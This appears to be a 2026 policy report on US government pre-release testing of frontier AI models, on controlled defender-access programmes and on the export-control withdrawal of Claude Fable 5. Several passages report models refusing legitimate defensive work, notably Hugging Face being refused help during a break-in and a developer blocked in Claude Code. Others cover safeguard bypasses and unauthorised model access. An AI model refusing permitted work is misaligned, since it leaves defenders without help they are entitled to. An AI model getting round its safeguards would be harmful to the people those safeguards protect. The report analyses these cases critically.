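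CAISI has also had trouble keeping staff. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that staff have left and that officials hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. This was apparently Chris Fall, whom MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* described in May as newly appointed. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. OpenAI, one of the companies that CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

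The science of testing is also unsettled, so more money would not solve every problem. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents behave in the real world. He gave the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking is right will miss a serious mistake made along the way. A cyber evaluation would have the same flaw if it counted successful exploits without checking whether the agent also attacked computers outside the test.

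CAISI's legal position is weak too. Nextgov notes that it began under an executive order from President Biden, and NIST says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed it to serve as industry's main point of contact in government. Because neither is a statute, an administration can change what CAISI does, or tell it to stop publishing, without asking Congress. CAISI also cannot compel a developer to hand over a model.

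Some critics told the Associated Press they fear that officials closer to the White House will alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more funding. Both could be right. A better-funded CAISI that published nothing would give the government better information, but outsiders could not tell if someone softened a finding.

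### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The order followed weeks of argument inside the administration. In early May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on a plan to require the Pentagon to safety-test models used by federal, state and local governments. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Politico published a leaked draft of the order later that month, which called on developers to give the government access to their most cyber-capable models up to 90 days before release. The White House did not sign that version. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes a delay of several weeks to political infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the programme should be.

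The White House's main change to the leaked draft was to cut the maximum period from 90 days to 30. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. They therefore got most of the reduction they wanted. The only other notable difference BGR found was that the final text added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the drafters had to consult. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, also calls the leaked and signed texts nearly identical.

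According to its text on the White House website, the order required the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified benchmarking process within 60 days. The process measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, including the president's science and technology adviser. The agencies can share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

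The other was a voluntary framework with three parts. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building counts as covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules that protect the model from theft, leaks and misuse by insiders. And they can work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early, so that those partners can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. (Another part of the order creates a clearinghouse for software flaws.)

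| | CAISI's agreements | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Those of five developers, before and after release | Those above a cyber threshold that the NSA's director determines |
| Subject | Cyber, chemical, biological and other national security risks | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Period of access | None stated in NIST's announcement | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
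| What the developer gets | Feedback on capabilities and weaknesses | Assessments "as appropriate", and a joint say in choosing partners |
| Legal force | Not binding, in the case of the 2024 memoranda | Voluntary |
| What the public sees | Some reports until the pause of June 2026 | A classified benchmark and an unpublished framework |

Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. News reports often describe the period as a review before public release, as in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The partners are supposed to find and repair flaws while few attackers have the model, but the order sets no minimum length for that stage. A developer could comply with the text by giving the government 30 days and the partners two days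 before selling the model to everyone.

A larger gap is that the order explains how the government will learn that a model is dangerous, but not what anyone must do next. No test result obliges a developer to delay release, and there is no official whose approval the developer needs. The order's section on frontier models also rules out mandatory licensing, the simplest remedy. A final clause says the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so neither a developer that feels mistreated nor a member of the public who thinks the government failed to act can sue under it.

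The ban on licensing limits only what officials can do under that section, and the order leaves their powers under other laws intact. The Commerce Department used such powers in June when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. A developer that turns down an invitation from the NSA therefore knows that another department can still restrict its exports. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but notes how much institutional machinery it builds.

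### Did testing delay GPT-5.6?

No government test result is publicly known to have stopped or delayed the release of an American model. The closest case is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The government asked for a limited release, and CAISI tested the model before the general launch. Public information shows that the government's request caused a delay, but not that CAISI's findings had any effect.

In late June 2026, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners while the administration worked on its framework. Axios, citing an unnamed source, called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The source said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's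 chief executive, Sam Altman, to make sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that around 20 organisations received access. Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. OpenAI says in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it limited the preview at the government's request and told officials which partners were taking part. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had to clear customers first. It also reports that, by OpenAI's description, the company supplied names and the government gave feedback. This feedback could have amounted to anything from optional advice to a veto, depending on whether OpenAI felt able to ignore it.

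CAISI carried out additional testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions, according to a source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) also reports that OpenAI had postponed the launch while US officials reviewed the security risks.

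The delay was probably about two weeks, but some of that time may have been useful to OpenAI anyway. The company had planned more red-teaming by outside experts during the preview, and it wanted to learn whether its safeguards were blocking legitimate work. Neither Axios' source nor the White House said what CAISI found, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

The White House denies that it approved the release. After Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how to release their models. This fits the executive order as a statement of law, but it is less convincing as an account of what happened. Techopedia relays a report that Lutnick called Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval, which is second-hand but consistent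 with Axios' account of the conversation. A competitor had also just withdrawn two models after an order from Lutnick's department. OpenAI complied, though it said publicly that it did not want this kind of access process to become the long-term default.

Critics call the result a de facto licensing system. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who sees a "backdoor licensing regime" built from older legal powers. They also quote Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who says the informal system has no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Critics worry that without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could favour one company over another and nobody could prove it. The source who spoke to Axios gave a more innocent explanation, that models this strong now get this treatment whoever makes them. Only published criteria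 could settle which explanation is right. A formal licensing law would at least have to state the test and how long officials can take, so the order may also have denied developers some protection by ruling out licences.

OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, did not reach Critical, the highest danger level, in cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit, but it did not put together a complete working one on its own. The government was still worried enough to step in, which makes the missing criteria more noticeable. It may have had a lower threshold or better tests, or it may have been more nervous after Mythos Preview.

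Officials had previously tried to influence a release without a published test. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos Preview from 50 organisations to another 70. The White House cited national security, and also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. The second reason has little to do with safety and suggests that the government was acting partly as a customer protecting its own access.

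CAISI had a clearer role in the return of Anthropic's Fable 5, though that model had already been on the market. Techopedia reports that CAISI verified a retrained safeguard. According to Forlini, Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Forlini mentions no delay or change.

### The framework of August 2026

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but officials would not say what the final version contained or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also reports a White House official's confirmation that the framework was complete, but gives no further details.

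Officials went over the framework with companies the next day. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies among those present. She describes the document as a current draft and says it was unclear whether the framework was final, although the White House had called it complete the day before. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the White House announced no agreements after the meeting.

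Outsiders know about the framework's contents mostly from the executive order. The framework should set out how a developer finds out whether a model is covered, how the government will protect a model in its care, and who counts as a trusted partner. Three sources told Axios that only companies in the process would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). They said the meetings covered open-source models but did not elaborate. It was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment to Axios, and the UK did not respond.

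The White House has not fully explained why it is keeping the framework private. The order requires the benchmarking process to be classified, but it does not classify the framework or require anyone to publish it. The closest explanation came from an official who told Axios that the administration does not have to broadcast a document to everyone just because it is unclassified. Forlini could not tell whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid comments from outside experts, or something else. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

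Since then, there has been no public sign that the White House has released the framework or that any named model has gone through it. In December, officials and companies that had signed the White House Accord met and agreed on dates for auditors and internal controls. CNA's report of that meeting does not mention the August framework. Companies may be using the framework privately, and if the process is secret, outsiders could hardly tell whether they are.

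### What the secrecy protects

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because a test loses its value if developers can train their models on the questions. The same concern shaped DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI and released in October 2026. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's Max Fenkell explains that models "overfit" to widely available tests, meaning they learn the test instead of the skill. Scale therefore made sure that no model had seen the questions. Another reason to keep a cyber test secret is that it may contain unrepaired flaws or methods that intelligence agencies use themselves.

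There is also a case for keeping the threshold secret, because a developer that knew the exact score at which a model becomes covered could aim just below it. But the order lets officials share their assessments with developers, and Axios reports that officials can also share the threshold as they see fit. Developers, who have the strongest reason to game the test, are therefore among the few outside government who may learn the threshold.

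None of these arguments is a reason to keep the framework itself secret. Officials could describe how a company applies, who chooses the trusted partners and how long officials have to reply without revealing any test questions. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

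The secrecy also favours the companies involved in the framework. They know how to prepare a model for review, and three of them helped to shape the rules, while a smaller developer may not know whether the rules apply to it. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview. That omission is odd because these developers cannot withdraw a model if a later test goes badly. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* adds that, judging by what has leaked, the framework does not address many of the main concerns about AI safety. The institute may be right, but a leak is a poor basis for judging the framework, and the White House could answer the criticism by publishing the full text.

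Testers can publish results without the test content, as UK AISI and Scale have done. UK AISI reported how many steps of its simulated attack Mythos Preview completed and how often it completed the whole attack. Scale reported that models answered about half of DualChem's questions correctly, and the best model about 67%, without making the questions available for models to train on. An attacker may learn from such figures which model is strongest, but developers already advertise this when they release a model.

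The US government could do the same after each release. It could name the model, give the dates of the test, and say whether officials asked the developer to change or delay anything. Researchers with security clearances could check the classified benchmark for the kind of mistake Kapoor describes, and report publicly on whether it measures what it should.

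## Giving vetted defenders access first

A developer can give a dangerous model first to people who defend networks and repair software, rather than shelving it or selling it to everyone. These users can then fix as many flaws as possible before attackers have an equally capable model. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in 2026. Each company chooses or verifies the users, relaxes some of the model's refusals for them, monitors what they do, and then gives more people access.

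Lowering refusals can be difficult because they come from two sources. Developers train the model to refuse some requests, and separate screening software blocks others. A developer can switch off the screening for an approved account, but it has to train a new version of the model to change what the model itself refuses.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test in which OpenAI asked its models for help with advanced attack techniques, such as getting past a login or building a chain of exploits. The public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of the requests with screening on and 2.0% with it off, so the model itself would have refused nearly all of them without screening. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself.

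One request was for a complete program that bypasses a Mac's password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies, which can keep a person logged in to websites. GPT-5.6-Cyber helped, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused even with the screening off. A penetration tester could use such a program to show a client what a thief could steal, but a thief could use it too. When a model helps with requests like this, most of the protection has to come from checking who its users are.

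GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses requests much less often than the public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but is not clearly more skilled. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on one benchmark that involves turning known flaws into exploits, while GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the standard version of ExploitBench, a harder test that uses flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. An attacker who got past the public model's refusals would therefore have much of the capability that OpenAI reserves for approved users.

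### Anthropic's invited partners

Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing itself. On 7 April it named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It said more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software would also get access to Mythos Preview. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new members were based in more than 15 countries and included providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Many maintain code that other organisations depend on. Anthropic chose organisations whose code could cause catastrophic harm if successfully attacked, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.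 Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

This is a sensible way to allocate a limited number of places, but outsiders cannot check how Anthropic applied it because the announcement does not explain the estimate or name the new members. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

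In August Anthropic began to offer the results of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to people who could not use the model itself. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that access is riskiest when users can give the model instructions directly, and that people who receive only a suggested repair or a security alert have far less opportunity to misuse it. Anthropic therefore put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws, and started working with security companies to build the model into their products. This reduces the risk but does not remove it, because a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker and anyone can get a copy of open-source code to scan.

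On 6 October Anthropic stopped relying on invitations. It expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which had until then lowered refusals only on its Opus and Sonnet models, and opened it to applications for Mythos 5.1. Glasswing's members moved to the highest of the three new tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the tiers as they stood in early December:

- Defense Access is for work such as incident response, malware analysis and confirming flaws. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to reply in two days.
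- Red Team Access is for penetration testing and writing exploits. Only organisations can apply, with up to 75 users each. Anthropic aims to reply in two weeks but says that high demand is causing delays.
- Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids and bank transfer networks. An organisation can have up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

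Some of the evidence is easy to verify. For example, a security firm applying for Red Team Access can cite its listing in a public register or a recent credit for finding a catalogued flaw. Smaller firms without such credentials need at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, public information about their testing services and proof of recent work. But applicants only have to "attest" to many of their security controls, such as background checks on staff, so Anthropic may be relying on their word.

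### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, took applications from the start. In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer requests, through the programme, while selling a more restricted version to everyone else. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 early participants. Eight were banks or other financial firms, such as Citi and BlackRock, and the rest were technology and security companies. OpenAI also gave the model to CAISI and UK AISI so they could test its capabilities and safeguards.

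In August OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and divided the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue switches off the screening on GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary defensive work, such as reviewing code and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red adds the specialised cyber models for penetration testing and exploit development. OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Blue. Blue members will probably still get very little help with attack techniques, since GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2.0% of those requests at the Blue tier in OpenAI's own test.

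OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity. From September, customers could use Astra with standard safeguards, but only a small group of "alpha testers" got its full cyber capabilities. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that this group included the US government, companies in the trusted access programme, and people and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name them.

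OpenAI said it would extend these capabilities through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration", but gave no date. In late November, Red organisations could use Astra with fewer refusals, while Blue members still had the same safeguards as ordinary customers. OpenAI said it was working on extending access. Even Red organisations needed separate approval to use another model, GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI had widened access to its older models but still reserved its strongest capabilities for a smaller group.

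### Who gets in, and who can remove them

The table compares the two programmes. Anthropic's launch announcement for Glasswing included no rules on removal or appeal, so those entries come from the Cyber Verification Program, which Glasswing's members have since joined.

| | Anthropic: Project Glasswing | OpenAI: Trusted Access for Cyber, later Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Route in | Invitation; since October, new organisations apply for Specialized Access | Application |
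| Who qualifies | At first, organisations responsible for critical software or infrastructure; now, those authorised to test critical systems | Blue: verified defenders, including individuals. Red: organisations doing authorised penetration testing or exploit work |
| Who decides | Anthropic; since October, it reviews applications with the US government | OpenAI |
| What the company keeps | Data on members' use, unless they have an exemption | Data on members' use by default; exemptions need separate agreement |
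| Grounds for removal | Activity that breaks Anthropic's policies, "in our sole discretion" | Whatever OpenAI considers necessary for safety, security or its business, without a refund |
| Appeal | No outside body; rejected applicants can reapply after seven days | No outside body; members can contact support |
| Government agencies | Some have had access since April; government red teams can now apply for Red Team Access | Same vetting as companies, with extra terms for government work |

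Data retention matters because a developer needs records to find misuse. Anthropic also requires by default that its staff can review what its automated systems flag. It had not fully opened the programme on Amazon's Bedrock service because Bedrock did not support this review. OpenAI also monitors use, and requires individual members to sign in with a physical security key so that a stolen password alone is not enough. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must also pass an identity check with a government document. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

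The promises members make are much firmer than most promises developers make to the public. Under its terms for organisations, OpenAI can end a customer's access if the customer gave false information, shared its credentials or used the model for an unapproved purpose. If a customer's breach of the terms leads to a third-party claim, the customer must cover OpenAI's liabilities and legal costs, and the usual limits on a customer's liability do not apply. Promises can therefore be backed by specific rules, monitoring and real penalties, but here these protect the developer. Neither programme's published rules require the company to reveal how many applicants it rejects or members it removes.

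Under the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic may turn down an organisation if it cannot confirm who the applicant is or if the applicant's main business is not defence. It also considers whether someone could force the organisation to hand over access, which presumably counts against applicants in countries whose governments have that power. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass on the capabilities or use them for something else.

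Governments have been among the first users. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reports that OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 federal cyber defenders in April and began briefing members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing partnership of the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. A source told Axios that government applicants went through the same vetting as companies. OpenAI's later terms for government users forbid offensive operations, so an intelligence agency that used this access to break into a foreign network would violate them.

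Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to at least two federal bodies, according to Axios. The NSA was testing it even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over safeguards. The US government now uses these models, tests them and helps Anthropic decide who else gets the highest tier. It therefore has far more information than most customers, but it also has an interest in who gets access. The White House, for example, opposed Glasswing's expansion partly because it doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power.

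### Unauthorised users and blocked defenders

Anthropic's restrictions apparently failed on the first day. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since Anthropic announced it two weeks earlier. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a Fortune article, cites Bloomberg as reporting that one member of the group was an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed where the model was using knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

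Fortune's article and a wire story, Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), both rely on Bloomberg's account, so neither independently confirms it. But the original evidence was fairly strong, as it included screenshots and a live demonstration (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, but neither confirmed nor denied that the access had taken place.

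Nobody is known to have suffered harm. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes, but outsiders have only the source's word for that. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report, so any monitoring by Anthropic had not led it to shut them out. Vetting Glasswing's members more carefully would not have helped, because the weak point was one of Anthropic's suppliers.

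David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but the incident is weak evidence for that. His point about the number of people with access is stronger, and it means that a developer takes on more risk each time it widens access. Anthropic's current rules limit this risk by capping the number of users in the two higher tiers and requiring them to work on devices their organisation controls.

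Safeguards can also fail in the opposite way, by blocking legitimate work. During the July break-in at Hugging Face, frontier models refused to help the company. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. The attacking agents therefore had fewer restrictions than the defenders. An access programme would have helped only if Hugging Face had already been a member, since even a two-day review is too slow during an attack.

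Smaller cases are more common but harder to verify. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes being blocked in April when he asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for interesting patterns in some new settings for git, a program that tracks changes to code. In a post on OpenAI's user forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher wrote that they had passed OpenAI's identity check but still could not get access, and that support staff had no way to escalate the case. Anthropic had approved the same person instantly. These are individual accounts, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* also reports that many defenders were running into frequent refusals.

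A defender who is wrongly blocked can ask only the company for help. Fintable (2026) published an email in which Anthropic's safeguards team said it would review wrongly blocked requests that approved organisations reported through a form. OpenAI asks members to check their account settings before contacting support.

OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra would prevent some legitimate defensive work. Forlini reports that in one OpenAI evaluation, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presented this as an improvement in refusing inappropriate requests. The figures do not measure how often Astra refuses appropriate requests, which defenders would need to know.

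### How long the head start lasts

Access programmes make sense only if defenders can use the model for a while before attackers get something equivalent. Attackers can steal access to the restricted model, get round the safeguards of a comparable public one, or wait for an equally capable open-weight model. UK AISI has measured how long that wait might be.

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The safeguards on such models offer little protection because, as CAISI notes in its assessment of GLM-5.2, people who run an open-weight model themselves can get round them.

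If this gap of 4 to 7 months also applies to Mythos Preview, which was announced on 7 April, an open-weight model would match it roughly between 7 August and 7 November. Defenders admitted later would get a shorter head start.

| Defenders | Earliest access | Head start if the gap is 4 months | Head start if the gap is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing's first partners | 7 April, or several weeks earlier for some | 4 months | 7 months |
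| Organisations added in June | 2 June | About 2 months | About 5 months |
| New applicants to the expanded programme | 6 October | None | About 1 month |

Widening access in steps therefore gives the first partners most of the head start, and organisations that have to wait until the developer is confident may get none. By the same estimate, the window for Astra closes between early January and early April 2027, and defenders who are still waiting for reduced refusals are losing part of it.

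The estimate is rough because it applies a gap that UK AISI measured on earlier models to a model that was much more capable than its predecessors. The Decoder reports that the tests covered specific cyber tasks and simulated networks, which may not reflect how well a model performs against a real, defended target. Open-weight developers could also catch up faster on some skills than on others.

Some evidence suggests that they are slower at writing exploits. UK AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder, it did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks, and could not reach the hardest levels of ExploitBench. A model could trail the newest US models this way and still be only 4 to 7 months behind. But by May, Mythos Preview had already run code of its own choosing in about half of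 the ExploitBench cases. If the hardest levels involve doing this, Kimi K3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview on this skill, and the head start on complex exploits may be longer than the table suggests.

Anthropic also gave a longer forecast. In June it still expected many other AI companies to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. This is compatible with UK AISI's estimate, because the first open-weight equivalent could appear well before many companies match Mythos Preview.

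A competitor's public model can shorten defenders' head start considerably, and OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 arrived soon after Mythos Preview. Anthropic later made its own Mythos-class model broadly available as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block dual-use cyber work. Defenders with full access would keep their advantage as long as the safeguards on such models held. Otherwise, attackers could use these capabilities without waiting for a model with open weights.

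The gap between closed and open-weight models would have existed even if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone with its usual safeguards, so restricting access gives defenders extra time only against attackers who would have got past those safeguards or who would have stolen access more easily from a public service. Anthropic said as late as 2 June that it knew of no developer with safeguards strong enough for general release of such capabilities. If that was true, the restriction gave defenders useful time before Fable 5 came out, but the claim also supported Anthropic's own decision to restrict access.

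A head start helps only if people use it to repair software. Six weeks after the launch, maintainers had fixed about one in seven of the serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. At that rate, a few months would be enough to fix some of the worst flaws but not most of the backlog. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing flaws is now the bottleneck, which makes extra months useful but means that a faster model does little to shorten the remaining work.

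### The case against private gatekeepers

Two private companies, which Axios has called cybersecurity's "kingmakers", now decide which organisations get the best defensive tools first. A hospital that does not qualify may be exposed to attacks that a better-connected bank has already guarded against, and the people who make that choice are not elected. Choosing organisations because an attack on their code could cause a catastrophe also favours widely used software over a local system that a small town depends on completely.

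Anthropic partly accepted this objection from the start. Its April announcement said that an independent body of companies and public organisations "might be the ideal home" for such work in the medium term. Eight months later, Anthropic still ran the programme itself, though with more government involvement. Willison, who was not a partner, thought that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. His argument is a fair defence of a temporary emergency measure, but a weaker one of a permanent system that offers no appeal to an outside body.

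The programmes also favour large firms. Five companies were in both Glasswing's first group of named partners and OpenAI's list of early participants: Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. OpenAI's list included no hospital, water company or local government. Large firms already have the paperwork to prove who they are and security teams that can use these models. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such capabilities, but Glasswing had only about 200 members after its June expansion. Large firms can also more easily afford Mythos Preview, which costs $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million tokens of output once a member has used up its free credits.

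Both developers reply that smaller organisations can benefit through the security companies they already use. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes partners, including Accenture, IBM and Cisco, that can use its models to find and fix flaws in customers' systems without giving the customers direct access. OpenAI also lets individuals apply for Blue, and Anthropic lets them apply for Defense Access. These options address much of the concern about protection, because a small water company probably doesn't need its own exploit-writing model. Competition remains a concern because the water company has to buy the service from an approved firm, and a security start-up without approval cannot offer the same thing.

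Developers also have a commercial reason to call a model too dangerous to release, because the claim attracts attention and they can then sell the model to worried customers. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman dismissed Anthropic's promotion of Mythos Preview as "fear-based marketing". Altman had an interest in saying so, and OpenAI itself restricted Astra's cyber capabilities less than five months later. According to Forlini, OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

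The publicity value of restricting a model does not mean that the danger is invented. On the day of the launch, Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release builds buzz, but that the caution was probably justified this time. UK AISI's tests later supported the claim that Mythos Preview was unusually capable, but they do not show whether Anthropic needed to restrict it for as long as it did or whether it chose the right people to receive it first.

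## When the government orders a model withdrawn

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, a model that was already on the market. Export controls are meant mainly to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign militaries, and the United States had never before used them to cut off public access to an AI model. The controls lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether they were lawful.

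### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 went to customers worldwide with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company doubled the staff working on Fable's safeguards in the month before the launch. Anthropic also set its screening software to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* cites an Axios report that the administration had already tried to stop the release.

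Amazon researchers then found a way round part of Fable 5's safeguards. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials about it. On 12 June, after phone calls between officials and Anthropic, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

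The two sides give different accounts of those calls. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused". A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that officials gave no details and wanted Fable 5 taken down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Both accounts could be mostly true if Anthropic refused to remove the model but offered to work on a fix. FOX Business also reports that the government had told Anthropic this release would be the first test of the executive order signed ten days earlier.

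Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter, received at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, that ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June, Lutnick eased the controls. Tech Policy Press quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He also exempted foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable until Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June.

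According to Anthropic's dates, the export controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. Customers lost Fable 5 on 12 June and got it back on 1 July, 19 days later, though those who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited a little longer. The US organisations that the government approved on 26 June were without Mythos 5 for at least 14 days. Press accounts of the withdrawal's length are less exact. Bove (2026), in Fortune, put it at two weeks, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* put it at three.

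### Is using a model an export?

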